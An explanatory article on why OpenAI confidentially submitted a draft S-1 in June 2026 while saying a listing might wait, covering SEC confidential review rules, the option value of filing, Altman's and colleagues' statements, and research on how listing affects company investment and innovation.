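# Why OpenAI filed for an IPO while saying it would rather stay private

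## What OpenAI filed, and what it and Altman said

On 8 June 2026 OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. An S-1 is the registration statement, with audited accounts and a list of risks, that a US company files before an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. In the same announcement OpenAI warned that a listing might be some way off, because some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said almost six months earlier that he was "0%" excited about running a public company.

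OpenAI was still private at the start of December 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told a Wall Street Journal conference in early November that the company expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) narrowed the timing to the first half of that year and described a private funding round that OpenAI had not yet completed.

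### Private companies, public companies and valuations

Private and public companies differ in who can buy their shares and how much they must tell investors. A private company sells shares by negotiation, mostly to investors it picks, and largely chooses which figures to publish. For instance, when OpenAI (2026) announced the close of its funding round on 31 March, it reported revenue of $2 billion a month and more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, but gave no figure for profit or loss. After an IPO, the shares trade on a stock exchange, where anyone with a brokerage account can buy them, and the company must publish accounts every quarter, even when the results are poor.

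Trading also gives a public company a share price that updates continuously. The company's market value at any moment is that price multiplied by the number of shares. A private company has no such price, so its valuation usually comes from its latest funding round, in which investors agree on a price per share before they invest. The pre-money valuation is the company's value at that price before the new money arrives. The post-money valuation is the pre-money valuation plus the new money.

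OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), dated 27 February, announced a funding round at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, with a first $110 billion of investment and more investors expected. The total had grown to $122 billion by the time the round closed on 31 March, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI closes record $122 billion round at $852 billion valuation* (2026). Adding that total to the pre-money valuation gives $852 billion, the post-money figure that most press reports use for OpenAI's value at the time of the filing.

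On these terms the new investors get about 14% of the company, or $122 billion out of $852 billion. Existing shareholders keep the same number of shares but own a smaller fraction of the company, so a holder with 1% before the round has about 0.86% after it. That stake is still worth roughly $7.3 billion, because the company now has the new cash as well. The arithmetic is the same when a company issues new shares in an IPO, except that the money comes from the public.

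OpenAI's $852 billion private valuation counts money that investors have promised as well as money they have paid. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that $35 billion of Amazon's share depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. Part of the valuation may therefore depend on an IPO.

### The statement of 8 June

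OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), announced on 8 June, consists of four sentences and a legal notice. The company wrote that it had "recently" submitted a confidential S-1, a draft that SEC staff review before the public can see it, but did not give the submission date.

The second sentence, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," explains why OpenAI made the filing public. OpenAI doesn't explain why it filed until the fourth sentence.

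OpenAI then wrote that it had "not decided on timing yet". Taken literally, this leaves open when the company will list, but not whether it will. The surrounding wording suggests the same, since it says a listing "may be a while" or may come "sooner", presumably before the date OpenAI would pick if it could finish its private plans first. But a few words are weak evidence, and none of them commits the company to listing. Xinhua's *OpenAI confidentially files for potential IPO* (2026) cautiously described the draft as an initial step toward a potential offering.

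OpenAI said it might wait to go public because there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company". It did not name those things, say how long they would take, or explain why public shareholders would get in the way. It claimed only that they would likely be easier, not that they would be impossible for a public company. It also did not write that it preferred to stay private for good. Its statement suggests that it saw advantages in staying private for some time but wanted to be able to go public early.

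Altman published a separate statement at around the same time. According to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), he named three goals for OpenAI: to build an AI that can do an AI researcher's job, to make the economy grow faster, and to give every person a "personal AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at many tasks). Associated Press' *We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it* (2026), a longer version of the same story, adds a pledge to share the gains from AI widely. Neither version connects the goals with remaining private, so treating them as the unnamed "things" would be a guess.

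The fourth sentence is the first to give a reason for filing. OpenAI called the choice "a complicated set of tradeoffs" and wrote that the submission "gives us the option to go public sooner if that ends up being best". In other words, it wanted to do some of the preparation before deciding. It did not say what would make an earlier listing "best", or for whom. Xinhua paraphrased the line as "in its best interest", which is a natural reading, but the original is vaguer.

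The legal notice below this cites Rule 135 under the Securities Act of 1933. The rule lets a company mention a planned offering without it counting as an offer to sell shares. It covers only a limited notice, which may be part of why OpenAI explained so little.

Some coverage went well beyond what OpenAI had said. In a Fortune article of 19 June, *Sam Altman was ‘0%’ excited to be a CEO*, Rogelberg (2026) wrote of an "imminent IPO" and of OpenAI's "decision to go public", then quoted the passage in which OpenAI said it had not settled the timing. OpenAI did not go public that year.

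### What Altman said, and when

The June article also set Altman's "0%" beside the filing, but he made the remark months earlier, on the Big Technology Podcast, in an interview with its host, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, at OpenAI's headquarters. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win*, published on Thursday 18 December 2025, says they met on a Tuesday. Fortune reported the remark the next day in Rogelberg (2025), *Sam Altman says he’s ‘0%’ excited to be CEO*, and the June article is an updated version of that piece. Altman was therefore speaking before the $122 billion round and before OpenAI's rival Anthropic announced its own move toward an IPO on 1 June 2026.

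Altman said he was 0% excited to be a public company CEO. He was in some ways excited for OpenAI to be a public company, but added that "in some ways I think it'd be really annoying". Most retellings leave out this second answer.

The rest of what Altman said, as Rogelberg quoted it, leans more toward a listing than the famous number suggests. He thought it "cool that public markets get to participate in value creation". He called it "wonderful to be a private company", but also thought OpenAI would be "very late to go public" compared with any earlier company. He gave two practical reasons for going public, that "we need lots of capital" and that OpenAI would "cross all of the shareholder limits and stuff at some point". Under US rules, a company with enough shareholders must report publicly even if it never lists. He did not know whether OpenAI would go public in 2026.

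Altman's distaste for the job is compatible with his reasons for listing, which concerned the company. A chief executive can dread quarterly earnings calls and still conclude that the company needs the money. In the quoted passages, Altman did not say what he would find annoying. Rogelberg, the reporter, offers a plausible list of his own: closer scrutiny, more regulatory oversight and weaker influence for founders.

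Altman was not always gloomy about public markets. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman sometimes wishes OpenAI were public*, described him growing defensive when the investor Brad Gerstner questioned him on another podcast, about six weeks before the "0%" interview. Altman said he sometimes wished OpenAI were public so that its critics could short the stock, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. He said he would "love to see them get burned on that". This was an irritated aside and I would not give it much weight, but it does make "0%" look less like a settled position on listing.

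Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, argued for listing without expressing reluctance. In an April 2026 interview carried by ABC News, she declined to give a timeline but said "I want us to be ready", and noted that public markets are much bigger than private ones. She also called going public a "credentializing moment", because outsiders would check the balance sheet and the SEC would supervise the company. By then, OpenAI was already measuring its revenue the way a listed company has to. Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, told the Associated Press that OpenAI "doesn't have a lot of other places to look" for the capital it needs to cover its costs.

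Altman had said much the same before the podcast. During a livestream on 28 October 2025, he described going public as "the most likely path for us, given the capital needs that we'll have". Edwards (2025) reported the remark two days later in *ChatGPT maker reportedly eyes $1 trillion IPO despite major quarterly losses*. Altman again gave capital as a reason in the "0%" interview, seven weeks after the livestream.

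### The restructuring and the Musk verdict

On the day of that livestream, OpenAI completed a restructuring that made an ordinary IPO far more practical. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and in 2019 created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, to help pay for its research. Taylor (2025), the board's chair, announced the new arrangement in *Built to benefit everyone* after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

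Two of the changes matter most for a listing. First, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all holders now own the same type of traditional stock, which rises in value in proportion to the company. Stock market investors know how to price such shares. Second, the deal with Microsoft, an early investor, lifted long-standing restrictions on raising capital, Fortune (2025) reported.

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. OpenAI put the Foundation's 26% at about $130 billion, which implies about $500 billion for the whole company. That is comparable to February's pre-money valuation of $730 billion, because the $852 billion figure includes the $122 billion that investors put in.

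The Foundation alone appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, so control is not divided according to those percentages. Unless OpenAI changed those terms before an IPO, the nonprofit would still choose the board after the public bought shares.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money early on, sued in 2024 over its turn toward profit. He sought hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to the company's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. OpenAI would have found it hard to sell shares to the public while a court was considering whether to end that status.

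On 18 May 2026, a nine-member jury in Oakland, California, took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted it and dismissed the case. The ruling did not settle whether OpenAI had gone against its charitable mission, as Musk pointed out when he promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

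Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the date by which Musk should have sued was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. Fortune (2026) noted at once that the verdict could clear the way for an IPO. OpenAI announced its draft S-1 exactly three weeks later. A draft S-1 with audited accounts usually takes months to prepare, so OpenAI had very probably begun work on it before the verdict, though it may still have been waiting for the outcome.

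## How a confidential filing works and how little it commits a company to

Once OpenAI submitted its draft S-1, SEC staff could begin reviewing it. OpenAI had not offered any shares for sale, and it could still drop the plan without the public ever reading the document. The SEC does not count such a draft as a filing, although nearly everyone calls it one. According to *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024), a set of answers from SEC staff, a company need not sign the draft, attach its auditor's consent or pay the registration fee until it files publicly.

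### Who may submit a draft in private

SEC staff began reviewing draft IPO filings privately in 2012 for smaller companies, after Congress passed the JOBS Act, which created a category called "emerging growth companies". In 2017 the staff opened the process to every company planning an IPO, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Fried Frank Discusses SEC Expansion of Nonpublic Review Accommodations for Registration Statements* (2025). OpenAI needed that change because its revenue, $2 billion a month by March 2026, was too high for an emerging growth company. The limit was $1.07 billion a year in 2019 and is only a little higher now.

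SEC staff widened the process again in March 2025, mainly to cover other kinds of registration. The law firm Goodwin (2025) quotes the staff's reasoning that the change would help companies raise capital without weakening investor protection. Linklaters, another law firm, called the changes "modest but helpful".

Bigger changes were pending when OpenAI filed. On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed an overhaul that could be the most significant reform of share offerings in over 20 years, according to Juarez, Pinedo and colleagues in *The SEC's Proposal on Registered Offering Reform*. It would mainly let many more companies use Form S-3, a shorter form for companies that are already public. In *SEC Proposes New Rules on Public Company Registration and Reporting*, the law firm Taft told companies to keep following the current S-1 requirements because the new ones had not taken effect. OpenAI therefore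 submitted its draft under the older rules.

A company of OpenAI's size has weaker legal protection for its draft filing than a smaller one. The Securities Act itself protects the drafts of smaller companies that qualify as "emerging growth companies." Larger companies rely on an SEC staff policy, and in *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017) the staff reserved the right to limit or end it. The staff advise these companies to request confidential treatment separately under Rule 83.

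### From the draft to the first trade

The draft should be substantially complete, but a company may leave out financial information that it reasonably believes it will not need by the time it files publicly. For example, a company that expects to publish next spring can omit accounts for a year that will no longer be in the required period by then. A company must also promise, in a cover letter, to publish its S-1 and all earlier drafts at least 15 days before any road show, the round of meetings at which a company and its banks market the shares. This promise is the main commitment that comes with a draft, and a company that neither holds a road show nor goes ahead with the offering never has to publish anything.

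SEC staff read the draft and reply with written comments. They might ask how the company counts its revenue, or tell it to spell out a vaguely described risk. They do not judge whether the shares are a good investment. The company answers and submits an amended draft, and the exchange continues until the staff have no more comments. The SEC publishes these letters no earlier than 20 business days after the registration takes effect. Trading normally starts within a day or so of the registration taking effect, so people who buy in the IPO can't read the letters first.

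A company can use this period to find out whether large investors want its shares. US law generally forbids a company to offer shares before it has publicly filed a registration statement, and submitting a draft does not lift the ban. Rule 163B makes an exception that lets a company or its banks "test the waters" with institutions that invest at least $100 million in securities, and with other institutions that meet the SEC's tests for accredited investors. They may do so before or after the public filing, and may ask about the price and size of the offering as well as general interest. The SEC's *Solicitations of Interest Prior to a Registered Public Offering* (2019), which adopted the rule, extended this freedom to all companies after only emerging growth companies had enjoyed it.

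A company doesn't have to file the materials from these meetings, though SEC staff expect to ask for copies. The SEC treats what a company says in the meetings as an offer, so investors who later buy the shares can sue over false or misleading statements. That gives a company a reason to wait until its S-1 is nearly settled, so that the figures it shows investors match the ones it will publish.

The company then files publicly. This version must be complete, with signatures, signed audit reports, consents and the fee. The earlier drafts become public at the same time, so readers can see what changed during the review.

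The road show can begin once the S-1 has been public for 15 days. It usually lasts a week or two, while the banks collect orders. The SEC then declares the registration effective, the company and its banks set a price, and the shares start trading, usually the next morning. A company that published its S-1 on 1 March could start its road show on 16 March and be trading by the end of the month. A company with no draft would first need months to prepare its accounts and go through the review.

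### What stays hidden, and what an announcement gives away

OpenAI's announcement left out nearly everything an investor would want to know. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Starts IPO Process With Confidential SEC Filing* (2026) noted that it did not include a proposed share price, the amount OpenAI hoped to raise, a ticker symbol, a breakdown of revenue or a formal list of risks. The public S-1 should also give the first detailed account of OpenAI's losses, computing costs and legal exposure.

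This silence is partly due to Rule 135, which covers only a limited notice. Rule 134 protects fuller announcements, but a company cannot use it until it has filed publicly. Companies don't have to announce a draft at all, so OpenAI could have said nothing.

Competitors and investors can still learn from a short notice that the company has a substantially complete S-1 and could therefore list within months. They also know they will get at least 15 days' warning before a road show, because the company must publish the S-1 first.

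Announcing a draft may also weaken its confidentiality. The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request government records but exempts confidential commercial and financial information. The SEC staff warn that a public statement about an offering may affect whether the agency can withhold the draft. This risk was probably small for OpenAI, because its notice disclosed that the draft existed but none of its contents.

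### Where a company can stop

A company loses least if it abandons an IPO before the public filing. It loses its managers' time and what it has paid lawyers, auditors and banks, but as Linklaters notes, it can avoid public disclosure entirely. It can also use the audited accounts in private fundraising and much of the text in a later draft. If it waits a year, though, it has to add newer accounts and meet whatever rules are in force when it files publicly.

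A company loses more by withdrawing once its S-1 is public. The SEC lists these losses as filing and legal fees, damage to the company's reputation and the disclosure of proprietary information. Withdrawing can't undo the disclosure, since rivals may already have read how much the company spends on computing or how much it earns from each kind of customer.

Calling off the IPO during or after the road show would probably hurt the company's reputation most, because investors will have had the chance to place orders and outsiders will suspect that demand was weak. The company can still refuse to sell at the price offered. Once trading begins, it could become private again only by buying out its new shareholders.

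The ability to withdraw can also help a company that wants to list. Large investors have a reason to understate their interest to try to get a lower price. They have less to gain from this if the company can withdraw and raise the money elsewhere.

A draft S-1 also doesn't prevent a company from raising private money. When the SEC proposed Rule 163B, the Center for Capital Markets Competitiveness, a business group, warned that sounding out investors for an IPO could count as public advertising, which would rule out certain kinds of private share sale soon afterwards. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb raised a similar concern. The SEC answered that this depends on how a company conducts the meetings, and that the company can arrange them to keep both an IPO and a private sale possible. OpenAI was seeking private investment in the autumn of 2026, months after submitting its draft.

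### Filing as an option

A confidential draft filing is similar to a financial option, which gives its holder the right to do something later without a duty to do it. The holder pays for the option in advance and uses it only if conditions turn out well. In this case, the company pays to prepare the draft and can then list within a few weeks of deciding to, if the SEC has finished its review.

Suppose a company would probably rather wait a few years before listing. Preparing now costs $50 million. There is a 20% chance that a good market for IPOs will open and then close again before an unprepared company could list. Listing in that market would be worth an extra $5 billion to its shareholders, perhaps because shares that would otherwise sell for $50 billion would sell for $55 billion. The expected gain is 20% of $5 billion, or $1 billion. After the cost of preparing, the company is $950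 million better off on average, even though there is an 80% chance that it won't use the draft in this way.

Preparing to list is worthwhile if the chance of a brief good market, multiplied by the value of catching it, exceeds the cost. If catching it is worth $5 billion and preparing costs $50 million, a chance of just over 1% is enough. A very large company's decision to file therefore reveals little about when it intends to list, because legal and audit fees are tiny compared with what it could gain or lose on the price of its shares.

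The answer changes with the numbers, as the table shows. All of its figures are invented.

| Case | Cost of preparing | Chance of a brief good market | Value of catching it | Expected cost of disappointing people | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $50 million | 20% | $5 billion | None | Gain of $950 million |
| Much smaller company | $50 million | 20% | $100 million | None | Loss of $30 million |
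| Brief good markets are rare | $50 million | 0.5% | $5 billion | None | Loss of $25 million |
| Waiting disappoints people | $50 million | 20% | $5 billion | $1.2 billion | Loss of $250 million |

In the last case, people learn of the draft and expect an IPO. If the company then waits, which it does 80% of the time, their disappointment costs it $1.5 billion, for example because investors demand better terms in the next private round. The expected cost is 80% of $1.5 billion, or $1.2 billion, which is more than the whole benefit of being ready.

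The break-even point in this case is a disappointment that costs about $1.2 billion, which is only about 0.14% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. For a company this large, the direct cost of preparing hardly matters, and the decision depends much more on how people react to the filing and to any delay.

The example also simplifies the timing. The draft is most valuable when good markets last a few months. If a good market lasts a year, an unprepared company can also go public in time, so the draft adds little. If it lasts only two weeks, even a prepared company will probably miss it because of the 15-day wait and the road show.

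### What research finds about easier exits

More companies seem to go public when the SEC makes it easier to start and abandon an IPO. Dambra, Field and Gustafson (2015), whom the SEC cites, studied the two years after the JOBS Act gave smaller companies confidential review and the right to test the waters. After controlling for market conditions, they estimated that the act led to 21 additional IPOs a year, an increase of 25%.

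The increase was largest among pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies, which may have particular reasons to keep research secret. The researchers called their results preliminary, partly because share prices rose throughout the period and they could not tell what would happen in a falling market. Companies also tended to use confidential review and private soundings of investors together, so the study cannot separate their effects. The companies studied were also far smaller than OpenAI.

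There is little evidence on how often companies abandon an IPO before filing publicly. When the SEC adopted Rule 163B, it had no data on emerging growth companies that had tested the waters and then decided against an offering. Abandoned drafts are also hard for researchers to count, because a company that never files publicly doesn't have to publish them. Studies of withdrawn IPOs therefore tend to miss companies that stopped before a public filing, when quitting is cheapest, and probably understate how often companies abandon IPOs.

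### The cost of raised expectations

OpenAI's employees had reason to care about the timing. In January, Fortune (2026) pointed out that an approaching IPO helps a company keep its staff, because few people want to leave just before they can sell their shares. The prospect of selling shares soon can also attract new employees. If the IPO is delayed, some people who had planned around a date may leave or ask for more pay.

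At about the time of the announcement, Altman told employees in a Slack message that he expected OpenAI to go public "within the next year", according to a report by The Information that Asianet Newsable relayed. He added that the timing was flexible and that filing now would let OpenAI move sooner if it chose. Employees with shares to sell probably remembered the forecast more than the caveat about timing.

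Outside investors were more confident about an IPO than OpenAI had given them reason to be. In late June, CNBC's David Faber said that many had assumed a 2026 IPO was already locked in, although there had never been much evidence for that timetable (Richmond, 2026, *OpenAI IPO May Not Be Coming Anytime Soon, Veteran Journalist Says*). OpenAI's warning about the timing evidently did not stop people from expecting an IPO soon. The filing contributed to that expectation, but so did earlier reports of a possible September listing.

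Faber was responding to a report that OpenAI's plans had slipped. Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that has committed about $65 billion to OpenAI, fell more than 12% on the Friday after that report, according to Quartz (2026). SoftBank had taken out a $40 billion bridge loan, due in March 2027, to fund its commitments. One day's trading is weak evidence, and the loss fell on SoftBank's shareholders rather than on OpenAI. But OpenAI depends on SoftBank's money, so a delay that makes it harder for SoftBank to borrow could hurt OpenAI too.

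Outsiders may also take a delay as bad news about the business. Without seeing the accounts, they cannot easily tell whether a company is waiting because it has better things to do in private or because its figures look poor. Altman faced this problem in September, when he called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). He would have had less to explain if OpenAI had never announced a draft.

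### How far OpenAI had got by late June

Newsquawk's *OpenAI does not have IPO timeline yet* cites a CNBC report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI had no IPO timeline and had not begun testing-the-waters meetings, the private talks that Rule 163B allows companies to hold to gauge investors' interest. OpenAI had therefore submitted a draft but was still early in the process, and a public filing, a road show and a price were further off.

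The lack of meetings does not prove that an IPO was far off, because companies can go public without holding them. SEC staff estimated that only about 37% of the emerging growth companies that went public between 2012 and 2018 had used them. Another study, of 313 such IPOs, found that about 71% of the contracts with banks permitted the meetings, but not whether any took place. Still, OpenAI would probably be asking investors for an unusually large sum, at a valuation that very few companies had reached when they listed. A company in that position would be unwise to publish its accounts before finding out whether large investors were interested, so the report that no meetings had been held fits a company that had given itself the option of an early IPO and was in no hurry to use it.

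## What is easier for a private company

OpenAI never said which plans it thought would be easier to carry out as a private company, so any list of them is inference. The burdens a company takes on by going public are well documented, though, and some would hinder OpenAI much more than others.

### Accounts and sudden news

A listed US company publishes audited accounts once a year and three quarterly reports in between, as Morgan Lewis' *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting Framework for Exchange Act Issuers* (2026) sets out. Each quarterly report is due about six weeks after the quarter ends and must discuss any known trend likely to affect the company's revenue or costs. A private company can give its investors the same information without giving it to competitors.

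Suppose OpenAI moved a fifth of its computing capacity from ChatGPT to research for six months, and its revenue fell by 10% from March's $2 billion a month. It would lose $1.2 billion in sales. As a private company, it would have to explain the drop to its board and main investors. If it were public, it would also have to explain the drop in two quarterly reports, and rivals could probably work out what it was doing with the computers.

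The SEC may soon ease this burden. On 5 May 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed letting companies file one half-yearly report in place of the three quarterly ones. The new form would require the same information over a longer period, according to Paul Weiss' *SEC Proposes Semiannual Reporting Option* (2026), and the SEC hoped the choice would encourage companies to go public or stay public. On 24 November, Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) still described the change as a proposal and reported that several Wharton professors think the SEC overstates its benefits and understates its harms. If the SEC adopts the rule before OpenAI lists, OpenAI could report less often, though its investors might still insist on quarterly figures because it spends so quickly.

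Companies would still have to report major events promptly, because the proposal keeps Form 8-K (Rourke Reed, 2026, *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S*). A company generally files this form within four business days of an event on a fixed list, such as signing a major contract, replacing its chief executive or discovering a serious cyberattack. The list does not include cancelling a training run or having an AI system begin to improve itself. But Nasdaq's rules require a company to disclose promptly any news that would probably move its share price, so OpenAI could not count on keeping such events quiet for long.

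Private companies also routinely brief some investors and not others. A listed company can't tell a shareholder about an important research result unless the shareholder agrees to keep it secret, and the shareholder then can't trade on it.

Another SEC proposal, made on 13 November, would cut what companies disclose about their executives' pay and perks, according to Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*. It might make running a public company slightly less annoying, but it has little to do with how OpenAI builds AI.

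### Lawsuits after the share price falls

In June 2023, three years before the filing, Altman was asked at a conference in Abu Dhabi whether he would take OpenAI public. He said he didn't want to be sued by the "public market, Wall Street etc", Mukherjee reports in *OpenAI CEO has no IPO plan due to ‘strange’ company structure*.

Shareholders can sue a private company that lies to them, but listing makes it much easier for thousands of them to sue together. Someone who claims fraud normally has to show that they relied on the false statement. Since the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Basic v. Levinson*, US courts have presumed that people who buy on an active stock market relied on the statement indirectly, because it affected the price they paid. Lawyers can therefore sue on behalf of everyone who bought while the false statement kept the price too high.

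For example, an executive might say in May that a new model is on schedule while knowing that its training has stopped. If the company admits this in July and its shares fall from $100 to $85, investors who together bought 200 million shares between those dates and still hold them could claim about $3 billion.

People who buy shares in an IPO have an even stronger claim over errors in the S-1, because they do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. The law that protects companies from many lawsuits over their forecasts does not cover IPOs. This is awkward for OpenAI because its valuation depends heavily on forecasts.

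Still, these suits are about misleading statements. A company that stops training a model and promptly says so hasn't misled anyone, even if its shareholders hate the decision. US courts also rarely overrule directors who acted honestly and informed themselves first. So Altman's fear of being sued is a better reason to make announcements carefully than to stay private.

The SEC has tried to reduce this burden too. In September 2025 it said it would no longer delay a company's IPO if its charter requires investors to take securities claims to private arbitration. Such clauses would prevent most class actions. The change may not help OpenAI Group, a Delaware company, because Delaware changed its corporate law the same year and many lawyers think the new wording prohibits these clauses.

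### A new share price every day

Once a company lists, employees paid partly in shares can see the value of those shares change by the minute, instead of once or twice a year.

Anthropic's first days of trading show how large the swings in a share price can be. The company listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. After a strong first day, the shares dropped 6% before the market opened the next morning, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). Moadel's *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (2026) reports that they fell another 9% on 24 November and traded below $83, even though analysts at the investment bank Canaccord had a target of $135. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) puts that week's low at $73.85. The shares closed 44% above that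 low on 30 November.

A company that wants to give a new researcher $500,000 in shares needs about 4,700 shares at $106.45 each but about 6,800 at $73.85. Each hire therefore dilutes existing shareholders more when the share price is low. A low price also helps competitors poach staff whose earlier grants have lost value. Employees usually can't sell in the first months after an IPO, so they may have to hold their shares through the steepest part of a fall.

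The share price's effect on employees is probably a bigger problem for an AI company than the reporting rules. A chief executive may not care what a pension fund thinks of a decision, but will care if the decision lowers the share price and 50 good researchers leave as a result.

### Activists and short sellers

Activist investors buy a stake in a listed company and campaign for changes, often by threatening to replace some of its directors. Short sellers profit if the share price falls, so they have a reason to look for and publicise a company's weaknesses. Both groups can make it more expensive for the company to raise money or pay people in shares, even though neither takes money out of the company.

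The investor Brad Gerstner has put pressure on both a public and a private company. In October 2022, when his firm Altimeter Capital owned shares in Meta, he published an open letter telling it to cut its staff costs by at least a fifth and spend less on virtual reality. Meta's shares fell by about a quarter that week after it reported poor results, and two weeks later it laid off 11,000 people. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, controlled most of the votes and could have ignored the letter, but the fall in the share price was harder to ignore.

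Altimeter also owns shares in OpenAI. When Gerstner asked Altman in 2025 about reported revenue of $13 billion against $1.4 trillion of spending commitments, Altman replied, "if you want to sell your shares, I'll find you a buyer", Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. As long as there are plenty of buyers, a critical shareholder can sell a private company's shares quietly, at a price agreed with the buyer. When a large shareholder sells on the stock market, everyone else sees the price drop.

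### The reason Altman gave his staff

Altman's oldest argument for staying private was about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. At the same event in Abu Dhabi, he predicted that OpenAI would make some decisions that "public market investors would view very strangely", according to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Maker OpenAI Is Staying Private So It Can Make ‘Strange’ Decisions* (2023). He called the chance of having to make a very strange decision "non-trivial". Reuters reported the prediction as being about "most investors" and, if Reuters is right, Altman expected private investors to be puzzled too.

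OpenAI had a more unusual structure in 2023, which capped how much its investors could earn. After it replaced the cap with ordinary shares in October 2025, Altman spoke less firmly about staying private. He told Gerstner that he was "a realist" and assumed a listing would happen someday, though OpenAI had no date for one and its board had not made a decision.

He returned to the argument in June 2026, in the Slack message that The Information reported. PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* gives the fullest account. Altman wrote that a listing would become less attractive if recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, looked likely to happen quickly. He expected that AI could change the world in ways nobody had predicted, and thought OpenAI might have good reasons to stay private while that happened. He added that OpenAI's need for computing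 power could bring the IPO forward. OpenAI declined to comment on the report.

This is the only reason for waiting that Altman is known to have given staff at the time, and it's still vague. He did not say what those good reasons might be. The following are guesses:

- OpenAI might want to keep a model to itself for months, and so give up the revenue from selling it.
- It might want to hide a research lead that quarterly accounts would help rivals to spot.
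- It might have to rewrite its S-1 repeatedly, because a description of the business from March could be badly wrong by May.

OpenAI may also prefer to stay private out of financial self-interest. If Altman expects the company to become far more valuable, selling shares early means giving up more of it to raise the same amount. A company worth $1 trillion that issues $50 billion of new shares gives up 4.8% of itself. If it waits until it is worth $2 trillion, it gives up only 2.4%.

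Fast self-improvement could also be a reason to go public sooner. If AI could do useful research on its own, OpenAI would want as many chips as it could get and would need money to buy them. Altman mentioned both considerations but did not say which would matter more if OpenAI's research suddenly sped up.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* was sceptical of Altman's explanation and argued that OpenAI had an ordinary financial motive to wait. Anthropic was growing faster, OpenAI was still burning cash, and a listing at that point might lower its valuation. Both explanations could be true, but the financial one needs fewer assumptions, and OpenAI would have had good reason not to mention it.

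Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also thought that AI was progressing very fast. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been "advancing drastically fast" since roughly the summer, and he called for a slowdown. Anthropic still went public two months later.

### What research finds about public and private companies

Altman's argument depends on stock market investors changing how companies behave. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) found some support for this by matching listed US companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry, using data from 2001 to 2011. The private companies invested about 6.8% of their total assets a year and the listed ones about 3.7%. Private companies also responded more strongly when their investment opportunities improved. The difference was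 largest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, which suggests that managers of listed companies were investing less to protect their short-term results.

The private companies in that study were mostly small, and a few people typically owned and often ran them. OpenAI, by contrast, has thousands of employee shareholders and several very large outside investors. Its managers already answer to people who want a return, so the company may have less freedom to lose by listing.

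Other studies suggest the opposite. *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?* (Gilje and Taillard, 2016) examines more than 74,000 drilling projects in the US natural gas industry, where the gas price is a fairly clean measure of how attractive new projects are. It reports that private companies responded less than public ones to changes in the price, apparently because they found it harder to raise money. Feldman and colleagues (2021) found in US corporate tax returns that public companies invested more than comparable private ones, particularly in research and development.

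OpenAI is probably more like the gas drillers than the family-sized companies in the first study, because its plans depend on building expensive things with other people's money. For such a company, the capital from listing could easily outweigh any caution that shareholders impose.

*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) examines how going public affects research by comparing US companies that completed an IPO with others that filed for one between 1985 and 2003 but withdrew and stayed private. Weaker companies may be more likely to withdraw, so Bernstein used movements in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each filing to separate the effect of listing from the effect of being a better company. A falling market makes companies abandon IPOs for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research.

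Going public did not change how many patents the companies produced, but later patents cited each one about 40% less often, a sign that the work was less original. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. The companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying technology from outside.

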